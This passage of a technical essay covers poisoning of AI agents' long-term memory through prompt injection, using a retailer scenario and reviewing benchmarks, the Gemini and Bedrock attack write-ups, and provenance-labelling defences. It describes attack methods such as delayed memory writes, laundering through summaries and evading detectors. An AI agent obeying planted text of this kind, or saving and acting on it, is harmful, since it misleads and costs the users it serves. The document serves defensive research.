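| Storage layer | All writes to that store | Content, location and the writer's credential | The user and the purpose |
| Operating system | Local file writes by any program | Account, process and path | The user, the purpose and remote stores |

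Where to enforce a rule depends on the information needed to apply it. The ban on agent writes to /policies/ is the same for every customer and purpose, so the retailer can enforce it at the storage layer by giving no agent a credential that can write there. Restricting Ana's session to changes in her own folder requires her identity, which the check at the tool already has. Using both layers also protects the refund policy if a developer adds a tool and forgets to route it through the check.

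The protected subsystem that Saltzer and Schroeder describe makes this easier. Only the subsystem's own programs have direct access to the data, and everything else must call them at fixed entry points. The retailer could build its memory service this way and keep the database credential inside it. Customer sessions, summaries and nightly jobs would all have to send their writes to the service, which could then refuse a write with no user or named job attached.

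### Establishing coverage

Proving that no unchecked route exists is hard, because it means anticipating every way a write could happen. Lin and colleagues give a condition that an auditor can apply to the store's contents. For every entry m in memory,

src(m) ≠ ⊥ and auth(src(m), m, t) = 1

Here src(m) is the authenticated source of the entry, ⊥ means that there is none, and t is the time of the write. The second part requires that the policy in force at that time allowed that source to make that write. An engineer can start from an entry and look for the request that created it, which may reveal a route that nobody listed. The following questions help to establish coverage:

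- **Which programs and people can change the store?** The agent's tool list leaves out scheduled jobs, backup software and employees' scripts, so the engineer should start from the store's own permissions. For AgentCore Memory, AWS recommends limiting which roles may save conversations.
- **What changes when the agent has no memory tools?** On a test system, the engineer can remove those tools, run a long conversation and the scheduled jobs, and compare the store before and after. Any difference came through another route.
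- **Whose permissions does each write use, and whose text went into it?** If a job reads many customers' conversations, the answers will differ.
- **Which files and summaries will later sessions read?** Each belongs on the list of protected resources, even if the product doesn't describe it as memory.
- **What happens to a write that matches no rule?** Saltzer and Schroeder favour refusal, because a missing permission soon produces a complaint, whereas a missing prohibition may go unnoticed.
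- **Does the check also run during set-up, restores and repairs?** A restored backup could bring back a poisoned entry that an employee had removed.
- **What did the last upgrade change?** The engineer should repeat the tests after each one, including the test with the memory tools removed.

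## What the check can and cannot stop when injected content steers the model

If a supplier's page leads the model to request a change to /policies/refunds.md from Ana's session, the check refuses the call however persuasive the page is. AWS advises operators to treat the model as an untrusted actor when designing their systems.

The refusal is certain only if every write to the file goes through a check and the facts the rule uses come from outside the model. An operator can then work out the worst case by assuming that an attacker chooses every call, without estimating how often attacks succeed. If the retailer's software keeps a running total of a session's refunds and stops at $200, the session can't cost the retailer more than $200 in refunds, even if the attacker controls the model completely.

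The check restricts the model to permitted calls, but the attacker can still choose among them. The check can't make the model pick the ones Ana wants.

### The same request from two causes

In one session, Ana asks the agent to have her parcels left at number 14. In another, she asks about a kettle, the agent opens a supplier's page, and text planted there leads it to save the same delivery instruction.

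| | Ana asks for it | The page leads to it |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | Ana | Ana |
| Action | write a file | write a file |
| Resource | delivery file in Ana's folder | delivery file in Ana's folder |
| Content | leave parcels at number 14 | leave parcels at number 14 |
| Decision | allow | allow |

The sessions differ only in why the model made the request, and the check doesn't receive that information.

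Suppose a check's decision depends only on the request and on trusted facts such as Ana's login. Suppose also that injected content can change the request without changing the principal, and that some requests an attacker would choose are ones a user might also make. Then the attacker's write can match the wanted write in every field, and a check that always gives the same answer to the same input must allow both or refuse both. If one in 500 saved preferences were planted, refusing them all would lose 499 good ones for each bad one blocked.

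Better rules won't help unless the check also receives input that differs between the two sessions, or the retailer is willing to block some writes that customers want.

### Narrower permissions for each task

The agent doesn't need to save a delivery preference to handle a broken kettle. If the retailer wrote a policy for each task, as Progent does, it could leave the memory tool out of this one, and the planted instruction would fail. But the agent could then no longer record useful details that Ana mentions in passing.

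The problem returns when the task requires a write. Suppose Ana asks the agent to look up the supplier's returns address and save it. The policy can fix the file in advance but not the address, because the agent has to find it. If someone has planted a false address on the page, the agent saves it using the kind of call Ana requested. Progent had the same gap in banking tasks where users didn't name the account to be paid.

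The retailer could also give the check Ana's own messages. In the kettle session she never asked to save anything, so a rule requiring a matching request would refuse the planted instruction. This works when she states the content herself, as with number 14, but the check can't verify an address that she asked the agent to find.

### Rules that use the session's history

A check can also depend on what has already happened in the session. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) gives the example of a program that may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor only needs to remember whether the program has read a file.

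The retailer could also refuse every memory write after the agent opens an outside page. If Ana asks for delivery to number 14 at the start of the session, the agent can save it. After the agent opens the supplier's page, the check refuses the planted instruction, but it also refuses anything Ana asks the agent to remember later that day.

Google's Gemini had a looser restriction of this kind. Johann Rehberger reports in *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*, on Embrace The Red, that Gemini generally avoided certain sensitive tools, apparently including the memory tool, while processing untrusted data. He found that text in a document could delay the memory write until a later turn, when Gemini treated the user's reply as a request for it and saved false facts about the user.

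A restriction that lasted for the whole session would have blocked the delayed write. Rehberger recommends a milder version that requires the user to confirm every sensitive call once untrusted data has entered the conversation. Google rated the flaw as low in both likelihood and impact, though its ticket did not rule out a fix. Gemini did show a notice when it used the memory tool, so an attentive user could have caught the false entry.

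A rule that depends on a session's history must also cover text that arrives through memory. If one session copies a supplier's claim into the shared notes, a later session can read the claim without opening an outside page. A monitor that starts each session with a clean record would allow a write influenced by the supplier, unless the runtime also treats the notes as outside text.

### What a monitor of single runs can enforce

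Schneider worked out which policies a monitor can enforce if it watches a system step by step and stops it before a forbidden step. The monitor can decide based on everything that has happened so far in a run, but not on what might happen later or what would have happened in a different run.

He showed that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties. A safety property applies to each run separately, and any violation is complete after a finite number of steps, so nothing that happens afterwards can undo it. The rule that no customer session may write to /policies/ is one, because a session breaks it at the moment of the write. Access control in general belongs to this class. If Π is the set of runs the agent can produce, the policy has the form

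for every run σ in Π: acceptable(σ)

Freedom from an attacker's influence requires a comparison between runs. One way to state it for Ana's folder is

for all runs σ and τ in Π: if trusted(σ) = trusted(τ), then saved(σ) = saved(τ)

Here trusted(σ) is everything that Ana and the retailer supplied in run σ, and saved(σ) is what the agent wrote to her folder. The supplier's page may differ between the two runs, but the condition requires the saved text to be the same. If the model's output varies by chance, we have to compare the probabilities of each result instead.

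An investigator can't tell from the log of one session whether this condition holds. The log may show that the agent saved number 14 after reading the page, but not whether it would have saved number 14 without the page.

Schneider discusses the problem in terms of secrecy, which concerns what someone can infer from a system's behaviour. Finkbeiner's *Temporal Hyperproperties* describes both secrecy and integrity policies as comparisons between two or more runs. According to *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025), Clarkson and Schneider named this wider class "hyperproperties" in 2008.

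A monitor can still enforce a stricter policy that blocks the influence along with some harmless behaviour. The code-only rule for /policies/ does this while blocking little that is harmless. The equivalent rule for Ana's folder would block all the agent's writes, leaving no reason to have the folder.

Some stricter checks give injected content another way to affect the agent's memory. Suppose a filter blocks memory writes whenever it finds suspicious text in the conversation. A supplier could then put suspicious text on its page to stop the agent from saving Ana's real preference, even though the supplier couldn't control what the agent did save.

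### How often planted text enters memory

Inspecting content may still catch many attacks, even if it can't guarantee that injected content won't influence the model. Dash and colleagues built MPBench, a benchmark of 3,240 attack cases in six classes, and ran it on OpenClaw and Hermes, with GPT-OSS-120B as the model in both.

In each case, the agent performs an ordinary task with material that contains planted text. The researchers then search its memory for the planted directive or a paraphrase. If they find it, they start a new session with a related request and check whether the agent's response reflects the directive. A language model makes both judgements, and the researchers compared a random sample with human judgements.

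The table gives the percentage of attacks that the agent stored and, among those, the percentage that influenced the later session.

| Attack class | OpenClaw: stored | OpenClaw: later effect | Hermes: stored | Hermes: later effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct instruction to save | 18.25 | 44.23 | 42.67 | 86.33 |
| Instruction that depends on a later reply | 67.89 | 13.79 | 76.00 | 92.76 |
| Claim repeated so that a summary keeps it | 45.10 | 11.31 | 85.17 | 69.86 |
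| False fact without an instruction | 8.33 | 5.93 | 64.50 | 42.12 |
| False record of an earlier success | 31.67 | 11.72 | 73.33 | 35.45 |
| Harmful step in a reusable procedure | not applicable | not applicable | 58.33 | 61.67 |
| **Average of classes** | **34.25** | **17.40** | **66.67** | **64.70** |

The later-effect figures leave out attacks that never reached memory, so they overstate an attack's overall chance of success. Lin and colleagues make this point about a similar experiment. Multiplying the two rates within each class and averaging the results gives an end-to-end success rate of about 5.3% for OpenClaw and 42.7% for Hermes.

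Dash and colleagues attribute much of the gap to how the agents use memory. Hermes saves information more readily and places its memory in the prompt at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw has to call a search tool to retrieve an entry. An operator could therefore reduce the risk by limiting what an agent saves and when it retrieves saved entries, but the agent would also remember less of the information it needs.

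The results come from one model, and another might behave differently. For email, Slack and web browsing, the researchers put the planted text into the prompt as labelled external data and told the agent not to trust it. In a real deployment, the text would arrive through a tool and might carry no such warning. The researchers also designed the follow-up requests to relate to the planted entries, so an entry might have less effect in randomly selected later sessions. The benchmark leaves out attackers who are themselves users.

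### Detectors of injected text

Dash and colleagues also tested four detectors designed for prompt injection. The best, PromptArmor, which uses a model with 70 billion parameters, caught 67.67% of the attacks and flagged 1.00% of harmless examples. CommandSans caught 52.33% but flagged 45.00% of harmless examples, which would make it hard to use on ordinary documents.

PromptArmor caught 84.44% of attacks with recognisable signs of an instruction, but only 42.50% of those that looked like ordinary facts or records. If a supplier's page includes a claim that a product's warranty has changed, a detector can't determine from the wording whether the claim is true.

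Even a low false-alarm rate can produce many unnecessary reviews. Suppose an agent reads 100,000 passages, 100 of which contain attacks. At its measured rates, PromptArmor would flag about 68 of the attacks and 999 harmless passages, so roughly 6% of its alarms would be correct. It would miss the other 32 attacks.

Adapting the detectors to memory poisoning helped some of them. PIGuard, a small detector, caught 46.66% of the less obvious attacks, up from 18.34%, but its overall false-alarm rate rose from 0.33% to 5.33%. PromptArmor's overall detection rate fell to 61.60% after adaptation. PromptArmor used the same Llama model that generated the benchmark's examples, so its results may not carry over to text written by people or other models.

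A retailer could still use a detector to block obvious attacks and send doubtful entries to an employee. It would be a mistake to let the agent write to a more important folder because the detector found nothing wrong.

### Harm that emerges after the write

*MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tests attacks whose harm isn't apparent from any single memory entry when it is written. Its benchmark has 1,227 cases, run on ten models with three kinds of memory. Some cases use one false entry. Others spread a false claim over several entries that each look plausible, or save an instruction that has no effect until a particular task comes up.

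Without a defence, the poisoned memory changed the agent's response to the one the attacker wanted in 62.55% of cases. With clean memory, the models gave the correct response 94.40% of the time. GPT-5 had the highest corruption rate, 66.87%, and GPT-4o the lowest, 54.67%, so a newer model was not necessarily safer.

A check that compared each new entry with existing memory greatly reduced the simplest attacks but was less effective on the others.

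| Percentage of cases with a corrupted response | No defence | Consistency check at each write | Combined defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One harmful entry | 45.37 | 4.77 | 3.94 |
| Harm spread over several entries | 51.73 | 22.54 | 11.64 |
| Harm that appears only in a particular task | 76.72 | 27.80 | 14.16 |
| All cases | 62.55 | 20.09 | 10.70 |

Besides the write check, the combined defence looked for unusual entries and gave less weight to unreliable sources when the agent retrieved memories. It cut the overall corruption rate to 10.70% with almost no loss of accuracy on clean tasks, so filtering helps but doesn't stop every attack.

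Gao and colleagues' 62.55% measures something different from Dash and colleagues' later-effect rates. It is the share of all cases in which the response changed, while the later-effect rates cover only attacks that the agent had already stored. Gao and colleagues also included some attacks that arrived as user input, though these succeeded less often than attacks through tool results and other agents.

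To examine why attacks survived the defences, Gao and colleagues removed the planted entries and repeated the same tasks. Removing single harmful entries made 95.7% of the corrupted responses clean. The figure was 88.9% for groups of entries that worked together and 92.2% for entries that depended on a particular task. Schneider's monitor can't make this comparison between runs. The researchers also knew which entries to remove because they had planted them, whereas an operator would have to find the suspicious entries first.

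The retailer has another chance to stop the harm when the agent later acts on what is in memory. If someone plants a false delivery instruction in Ana's folder, the shipping tool can refuse any address that she hasn't confirmed through her account. The false entry remains in memory, but the agent can't use it to redirect a parcel. The agent could still tell her the wrong destination.

### A manager's session and a user's own message

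A check on the principal offers little protection when injected content steers the session of someone with broad permissions. Suppose a manager who can approve refunds of up to $5,000 asks the agent to compare suppliers' terms, and text on one supplier's page leads the model to request a $4,900 refund on a customer's order. The check allows the refund because the login token correctly identifies the manager and the amount is under her limit.

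The token proves that the request came from the manager's session, but not that she wanted the refund. Checking her identity again would give the same result, because the attacker hasn't impersonated her.

The retailer could split the manager's work into two sessions. One would read suppliers' pages but have no access to refunds or customers' orders, and the other would approve refunds but not open outside pages. The manager would have to carry her conclusions between them herself, which is less convenient. But text on a supplier's page would no longer reach a model that could spend $5,000.

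Injected content can also arrive in what appears to be the user's own message. Microsoft (2026) found "Summarize with AI" buttons on websites that opened an assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contained a request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it in future. Because the visitor clicked the button, the prompt came from her own session, so a policy that accepted every user message as proof of the user's wishes would accept this one too.

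In a 60-day review of links in email traffic, Microsoft identified 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies. The companies were legitimate businesses in more than a dozen industries, and one sold security products. Microsoft counted attempts and does not say how many changed an assistant's memory. It says effectiveness varied between assistants and over time.

Microsoft also says that it could no longer reproduce several previously reported behaviours in its Copilot assistant. Its protections include filters for known attacks, separation of users' instructions from outside content, and settings that let people inspect and delete memories. Separating input by source probably helps less against these buttons than against instructions hidden in a document, because the button's prompt arrives through the user's own input.

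### A correct policy file and a wrong answer

Suppose nobody changes /policies/refunds.md, but Ana's folder contains a false record that she has used up her refunds for the year. When she reports the broken $60 kettle, the agent reads both files and tells her she can't have a refund. The policy file has kept its integrity, since nobody altered it without permission, but the agent's behaviour has lost its integrity because it no longer follows the policy.

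Lin and colleagues describe work by Xu and colleagues in which a sufficiently prominent memory overrode a user's explicit instruction. The memory could determine which tools the agent used, in what order and with which arguments. Lin and colleagues also cite Pan and colleagues, who found that changing the selection or order of an agent's experiences during consolidation could alter its later behaviour, even when each experience remained valid. Checking each entry's accuracy would therefore miss some of the ways memory can change an agent's behaviour.

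The refund limit still holds no matter what a false memory leads the agent to promise. But if the agent wrongly denies Ana her $60, there may be no tool call to check. The retailer could reduce this risk by having ordinary code work out her eligibility from the order records and show her the result outside the chat.

Schneider's account of availability helps explain why stopping bad actions isn't enough. A requirement that nobody be denied a service forever isn't a safety property, because a delay of any length could still end. Adding a deadline makes it one, and a monitor can then detect a missed deadline. But halting the agent then wouldn't give Ana her refund, so someone would still have to handle her claim.

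*When AI Remembers Too Much*, from Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrates a related attack on a travel assistant built with Amazon Bedrock Agents. The assistant read a malicious page, and the automatic session summary carried instructions from the page into memory. In a later session, Bedrock placed that memory among the system instructions. The assistant then booked the user's trip normally but also sent the booking details to the attacker through its web-reading tool.

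The researchers hadn't changed the operator's instructions, and the assistant already had permission to use the tool. A rule limiting the tool to approved websites would have blocked the connection to the attacker's server, even with the malicious memory in place. Unit 42 recommends this kind of restriction. It would need to cover every tool that can send data outside the system, and the attacker must not be able to collect the data through an approved site.

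Unit 42 ran the demonstration with Bedrock's optional guardrails switched off. Amazon responded that its guardrail against prompt attacks provides effective protection. Unit 42 agrees that Bedrock's built-in protections can mitigate this attack, and says the problem isn't a vulnerability in the platform. The post gives no measured success rate with the guardrail on. Palo Alto Networks sells some of the other protections it recommends.

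### How far one bad entry can spread

Unit 42 gave each user of the travel assistant a separate memory, so the malicious entry could affect only the person who had submitted the page. The retailer's customer folders likewise limit the damage to one of its 10,000 customers, but damage from a malicious entry in the shared notes isn't limited to one customer.

Suppose an attack has a 34.25% chance of entering either location, which was the average storage rate for OpenClaw. One attempt then exposes an average of 0.34 customers if it targets Ana's folder and 3,425 if it targets the shared notes. Dash and colleagues didn't test shared memory, so the actual chance could be quite different. But as long as the chance is the same for both locations, an attempt against the shared notes exposes 10,000 times as many people on average.

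Only some of those people would receive a wrong answer. A false note about kettles may affect only customers who ask about kettles. If 300 customers ask about them in a month and the note changes the answer in 17.4% of those conversations, about 52 customers get bad advice. The operator can reduce that number by finding the note sooner or by requiring an employee to approve shared notes before other sessions read them.

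At the lowest level of AWS's maturity scale for memory controls, agents, users and sessions share memory without separate namespaces, and contamination between sessions looks the same as normal operation. The next level separates memory by user or session and adds basic access controls.

Those controls must also limit which agents can reach each memory. Unit 42 later reported that the starter toolkit for AgentCore automatically created a role that risked letting agents access each other's data. According to SecureW2's *AWS Bedrock ‘Agent God Mode’*, the role let any agent read and poison every other agent's memory. AWS responded that nobody should use these automatically created roles in production. If the retailer had kept such a role, a steered warehouse agent could have changed both Ana's and Ben's memories, even though the support agent kept their folders separate.

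## Policies that follow where remembered content came from

If the runtime also gives the policy check a record of where the address came from, the check can distinguish Ana's own request to use number 14 from one planted by a supplier's page. The retailer can then write a rule that allows the save Ana requested and refuses the planted one.

A text's provenance is the record of where it came from. Memory makes provenance more useful but harder to keep. An agent may read a page weeks before making a tool call influenced by it, and by then it often has only its own summary of the page.

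### Integrity labels and Biba's rule

An integrity label is the runtime's record of how far an action may rely on a piece of content. The retailer could use three labels, from least to most trusted: *external* for web pages and suppliers' emails, *user* for what a logged-in customer types, and *operator* for the retailer's own files and order database. The runtime chooses the label based on the channel through which the content arrived, so a web page still gets the *external* label even if its text is written as if it came from the retailer.

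In a 1977 report, *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems*, Kenneth Biba dealt with what happens when trusted and untrusted data mix. Under his low-water-mark policy, as Hu, Mohammadi and colleagues (2026) summarise it in *ClawMMU*, anything that reads untrusted data becomes untrusted itself. For memory, this means that derived content takes the lowest label among its inputs:

label(m) = min { label(x) : x is an input to m }

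Suppose Ana writes that her kettle arrived broken, and the agent then opens the page with the false recall notice. When the session ends, a model saves a summary of it as a note in Ana's folder.

| Content | Where it came from | Label |
|---|---|---|
| "The kettle arrived broken" | Ana's session | user |
| The maker has recalled the kettle and owes buyers $190 | supplier's page | external |
| Note: Ana's kettle is broken, recalled, and she is owed $190 | both of the above | external |
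| Ana paid $60 for the kettle | order database | operator |

A week later Ana asks for her money, and the agent reads the note and requests a $190 refund. The $200 limit alone would allow this. Suppose the retailer also requires the refund amount to come from content labelled operator. The check then refuses $190, because that figure comes only from an external note, but allows $60, which the agent can take from the order record. The agent can still use the note to tell Ana what the supplier's page said.

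The rule treats every input as a possible influence on the result, even one that had no effect. The runtime can therefore apply the rule during a session, without comparing that session to one in which the page was missing. But Ana's true report of a broken kettle also gets the external label, because it shares a note with the page.

### How a summary hides its sources

The rule works only if the label stays attached when the model summarizes the content. Many agents store only the text the model wrote, which may not show where the content came from. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a web page recommends a workflow and the stored note presents it as the user's own. The note contains no suspicious wording for a filter to find, and in a later session the agent may act on it as if the user had asked.

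Xu and colleagues found that summarising normally launders content in this way. They had several models write memories from sessions that contained planted content. On tasks based on AgentDojo, the memories presented that content as user history, an established workflow or a confirmation in 95.8% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. With one small model, Qwen2.5-3B, 99.0% of the memories were laundered but only 8.3% led to the attacker's action. A memory store can therefore be full of misattributed text even when few attacks succeed, and a different model, or the same model in a later task, might act on that text.

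One might hope that the model could keep track of the sources itself. Xu and colleagues tried this in several ways:

- They told the model to mention sources in its notes. Without a separate check on tool calls, attacks on their synthetic tasks succeeded in 96.7% of cases with Qwen2.5-3B and 100% with Llama3-8B, which is no better than with ordinary summaries.
- They searched ordinary summaries for signs of an untrusted source. Attack success didn't change, because the summaries had already lost those signs.
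- They asked a model to work out the source when the agent was about to act. A strict version blocked every legitimate task, and a permissive one let 98.4% of attacks through.

The label therefore has to be in a field that ordinary code writes and the model can't edit. If the model wrote the label, a page that steered the model could also make it choose the wrong one.

### Labels within a single session

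Two systems from 2025 established this approach for agents. CaMeL, from Debenedetti and colleagues' *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, separates the data an agent reads from the control of what it does next, and checks the origin of each tool argument. FIDES, from Costa and colleagues' *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, is a planner that labels data for integrity and confidentiality and refuses calls whose labels break the policy. Both enforce their policies in ordinary code.

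Neither FIDES nor CaMeL tracks where content came from once it enters long-term memory. FIDES discards its labels when a run ends, as Ouyang and Hou (2026) point out in *MemLineage*. CaMeL checks arguments only within one execution, according to Hu and colleagues. If the agent saves a supplier's claim on Monday, nothing marks it as external when the agent reads it on Friday.

Later systems cover parts of this gap. NeuroTaint (2026) traces untrusted content across sessions, but *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) classes it as an offline auditor, which can't stop a call. MemTX can withdraw memories derived from a bad source but doesn't check tool arguments. Three other designs from 2026 carry labels through memory and use them to decide whether a call may run.

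### Recording what each memory was made from

MemLineage stores every memory with its writer, a trust level and a list of its parents, which are the earlier entries in the model's context when it wrote the new one. A cryptographic signature covers the whole record, so if someone changes a trust level in the database, the signature no longer matches and the system drops the entry. The system also needs the list of parents to trace what the writer had read, because an agent's signature is valid even on a summary that hides an untrusted source.

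Trust levels run from 0 for trusted content to 3 for external content, so a higher number means less trust. Each link from a parent p to a new memory c also has a weight w(p, c) between 0 and 1, an estimate of how much the parent influenced the memory. The operator chooses a threshold τ, and MemLineage computes

trust(c) = the highest trust(p) among parents with w(p, c) > τ

The parents of Ana's note are her message, at level 0, and the supplier's page, at level 3. If the page's weight is above τ, the note gets level 3. If only the message's weight is above τ, the note gets level 0 and counts as trusted.

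The simplest weighting gives everything in the model's context a weight of 1, which amounts to Biba's rule. Alternatively, a second language model can estimate how much each parent mattered. This avoids marking a memory as untrusted because of a page that had little to do with it, but the second model may score an important page too low.

Ouyang and Hou prove that if every link on a path from an untrusted source to a memory has a weight above τ, the memory stays untrusted. The proof goes link by link, since an untrusted parent always makes its child untrusted when the link's weight is above τ. The guarantee therefore depends on the weights. Suppose a judge gives 0.9 to the first summary of a page and multiplies the weight by 0.7 at each further summary, so the weights are about 0.90, 0.63, 0.44, 0.31 and 0.22. With τ at 0.3, the untrusted label lasts through four rounds of summarising and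 disappears in the fifth. An operator who tested only one round would miss this, and raising τ would make the label disappear sooner.

Before a sensitive call, such as a payment or an email, MemLineage looks for the memories that the call's arguments mention and can refuse the call if any of those memories is untrusted. It can also repair the call. For example, if a payment's recipient comes from a planted note and a trusted copy of the bill contains the correct recipient, ordinary code substitutes the trusted value.

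The threat model assumes an attacker who knows the whole design and controls some of the web pages, documents or tool outputs that the agent reads. The attacker can't alter the runtime, steal signing keys or tamper with the model.

Ouyang and Hou's main test uses no live model and fixes the attacker's steps in advance, so each attack either always succeeds or always fails. Signatures alone stopped entries from an unregistered writer, but not poisoned entries that arrived by a legitimate route or malicious text whose origin was hidden when the agent summarized it. MemLineage stopped all three. The test confirms that the mechanism works as designed but doesn't measure how often the attacks would succeed against a real agent.

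The trials with live models were small. In 20 runs with GPT-5.3-Codex, the unprotected agent made the planted call 25% of the time and the protected agent never did, though this is consistent with a true rate of up to 16%. On six banking cases from AgentDojo, with an agent set up to trust tool output, every attack succeeded without MemLineage and none did with it. The agent completed two of its own six tasks when the system only refused bad calls, and four when the system could also repair them. But the trusted values for those repairs came from the benchmark's answer key, and a real bank or retailer would need its own authenticated source.

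### Matching the trust in a memory to the risk of a call

The Provenance-Preserving Memory Firewall (PPMF), Xu and colleagues' own defence, ranks sources by trust instead of estimating influence. Its six levels, from least to most trusted, are unknown, external, trusted tool, user history, user-confirmed and system. Each kind of call requires a minimum level.

| Kind of call | Least trust its supporting memories may have |
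|---|---|
| Reading information | external |
| Navigating to a page | user history |
| Changing something outside the agent, buying, or altering credentials | user-confirmed |

If S(a) is the set of memories that support call a, and ρ is the risk of that call, the rule is

allow a only if min { trust(m) : m in S(a) } ≥ required(ρ)

Xu and colleagues call this principle non-amplification. A summary can preserve information but can't give it more authority than its least trusted source had. The only exception is when the platform has recorded a confirmation for the same user, target and type of action. The note about the recall therefore can't support a refund. Neither can an old preference in Ana's own words, because it counts only as user history.

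The firewall finds the memories that support a call by looking for memory identifiers in it. If there are none, it compares arguments such as account numbers, recipients and web addresses with those recorded for each memory. When several memories match, it keeps them all and applies the lowest level among them, so an unrelated confirmed memory can't make a planted account number acceptable. When a trusted tool reads a web page, its result keeps the page's label.

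The attacker in this threat model writes content that the agent reads during one task and tries to use it to trigger an action in a later task. The attacker can't change labels, confirmations or the risk assigned to a tool. The threat model doesn't cover attacks that trick the user into giving a genuine confirmation.

The tests followed the same two steps. On 96 malicious AgentDojo-based cases, memories written by Qwen2.5-14B led to the attacker's action 49.0% of the time without a defence and never with PPMF. In another test, an attack counted as successful only if it changed something on a local web server. All 20 attacks succeeded without a defence. A content filter reduced the success rate to 30% but also blocked all five legitimate tasks. PPMF stopped every attack and blocked none of the tasks.

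The perfect record on legitimate tasks is weak evidence about everyday work in which nobody has confirmed anything in advance, because each test task came with the recorded confirmation that the rule requires. The confirming memory must also be among those that reach the check. When Xu and colleagues added 20 irrelevant memories, the agent completed 79.4% of legitimate tasks with ten memories retrieved at a time and 99.0% with 20.

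PPMF was also tested with deliberately damaged labels. With 20% of the provenance records missing, no attack got through, because PPMF treats missing information as untrusted, but success on legitimate tasks fell to 81.4%. Wrong labels were more dangerous than missing ones. Forging 10% of the confirmations let 8.8% of attacks through, and marking 10% of the risk levels too low let 11.2% through.

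### Authority that rewriting cannot raise

Louck calls a defence malleable if an attacker can raise a memory's authority by transforming it. The attacker can have the agent paraphrase the text, get a trusted tool to repeat it, or plant several items that appear to confirm one another. These methods can easily change both the wording of a memory and an estimate of which source influenced a summary.

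When the runtime stores a memory, Louck's alternative, TMA-NM, fixes what that memory can be used for, based on the channel it came through. External content can't support any consequential action, the agent's own notes can inform an answer, and content from users and authenticated tools can support an action. Anything derived from external content keeps the external restriction, even if the agent rewords it. A trusted tool's output is also untrusted if any of its inputs was. Only independent trusted parties or a new approval from the user can lift the restriction for a particular action.

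As in the other designs, the attacker controls untrusted content but can't break cryptography. Louck also assumes that the attacker can't forge the channel label or use the user's approval channel.

The proof uses TLA+, a language for describing a system as a set of states and the steps between them. A program called a model checker examined all 3,270 states that a small version of the system, with three memory slots and at most two sessions, could reach. External content did not cause a consequential action without the required approval in any of them. When the model used a rule based on content or derivation links, the checker found a failure in which the agent stored untrusted text, paraphrased it and acted on it. Turning off the labels at write time also led to a failure.

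To extend the result to larger systems, Louck checked an inductive invariant, a condition that holds at the start and still holds after every possible step. The checker verified each step within the small model. A proof by hand covers the same steps for any number of memories and sessions, and a fully machine-checked version remains future work. A separate test of the actual software covered 120 configurations of its rule for actions.

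Louck then compared five approaches on eight models, with tasks from twelve fields such as payroll and travel. The table shows the percentage of attacks in which the agent carried out the attacker's action.

| Defence | Direct attack | Laundered attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84 | 68 |
| Scoring the content | 0 | 68 |
| Tracking derivation links | 0 | 47 |
| Labels within one session | 84 | 68 |
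| TMA-NM | 0 | 0 |

With 192 attempts for each type of attack, the true rate for TMA-NM could still be as high as 2%. The design also worked with Mem0, a production memory system that rewrites what it stores. The unprotected agent acted on planted content in 50.0% of 96 runs, and the protected agent did so in none. The protection worked because TMA-NM kept the labels in its own records, where Mem0's rewriting couldn't affect them.

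The rival defences in the table are Louck's own simplified versions. The single-session defence treats everything in memory as clean, so it is bound to fail against poisoned memory. The comparison with the version that uses derivation links is more interesting, because that version represents MemLineage.

Louck mainly criticizes MemLineage for labeling a memory as trusted by default when no parent has a weight above the threshold. An attacker who can make the judge score a planted page low therefore gets a trusted note. Louck also tried a stricter version that refuses an action unless a trusted link clearly supports it. The success rate of attacks through the agent's summaries fell from 78% to zero, but attacks through a trusted tool that repeated planted text still succeeded 74% of the time. The stricter version also blocked every legitimate action with an unclear source.

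Ouyang and Hou describe the same weakness themselves. If the runtime fails to record a parent, or the weight of an untrusted parent falls below the threshold, the planted call goes through. Their strict mode closes these gaps, but it refuses a direct reminder from the user unless the reminder has a recorded trusted parent or a fresh confirmation. Their main results used the simple method of giving every item in the context a weight of 1, which paraphrasing doesn't reduce.

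The criticism is therefore strongest when an operator relies on a model to judge influence, or when some writes have no recorded parents. TMA-NM also depends on knowing what the agent had read, but in TMA-NM no estimate of influence can make a memory more trusted. That seems safer for payments and other actions that are hard to undo.

### Revoked content that comes back

A label can also go out of date. Suppose the retailer learns that the recall notice is false and deletes its copy of the page. The note in Ana's folder remains, and so does anything the nightly job has written from it. If an engineer then restores last week's backup, the page returns too, with a label that was correct when the backup was made.

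ClawMMU deals with this by giving each source a revocation counter that starts at zero. Every memory records the counters of all the sources it came from, directly or through other memories. Ana's note would record the supplier's page at 0. When the retailer revokes the page, the counter goes up to 1. The next time the agent retrieves the note, the runtime finds that the recorded 0 doesn't match the current 1, so it disregards the note's old label and processes the note again as new content.

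Hu and colleagues keep the current counters outside the backups, so restoring an old copy of memory doesn't restore the old counter, and the note remains invalid. The retailer also doesn't have to find every copy of the bad text in caches and search indexes, because the system compares the counters when the agent uses the memory.

According to Hu and colleagues, neither MemLineage nor TMA-NM revokes derived memories. If a system did, and its summaries combined many sources, revoking one widely used page might invalidate most of the memories derived from whole sessions, as in the LinEra deletion experiment.

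ClawMMU also treats the model itself as an input with the lowest level of trust, because planted text can steer whatever the model writes. Every note the agent writes therefore starts at that level, even one based only on Ana's message, and only its owner can raise it. This rule is stricter than those in the other designs. No one has built ClawMMU yet, so there are no measurements of how many attacks it would stop or how often it would ask for approval.

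### What the guarantees depend on

All of these designs assume the source labels are correct. A label based on the channel can identify where text entered the system but not always who wrote it. For example, if a "Summarize with AI" button submits a prompt written by a company, the runtime would label that prompt as the user's own, and every later step would keep the wrong label. The same problem occurs if an attacker takes over a supplier's tool that the retailer trusts.

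The runtime must also label every write. OpenClaw's nightly job updates memory without a tool call, so a system that labels only tool calls would miss it. The effect of a missed write depends on how the system treats unlabelled memories. PPMF assigns them the lowest level, so the agent loses some useful memories. MemLineage's ordinary setting treats a derived memory with no recorded parents as trusted, so an attacker could benefit from the missed write.

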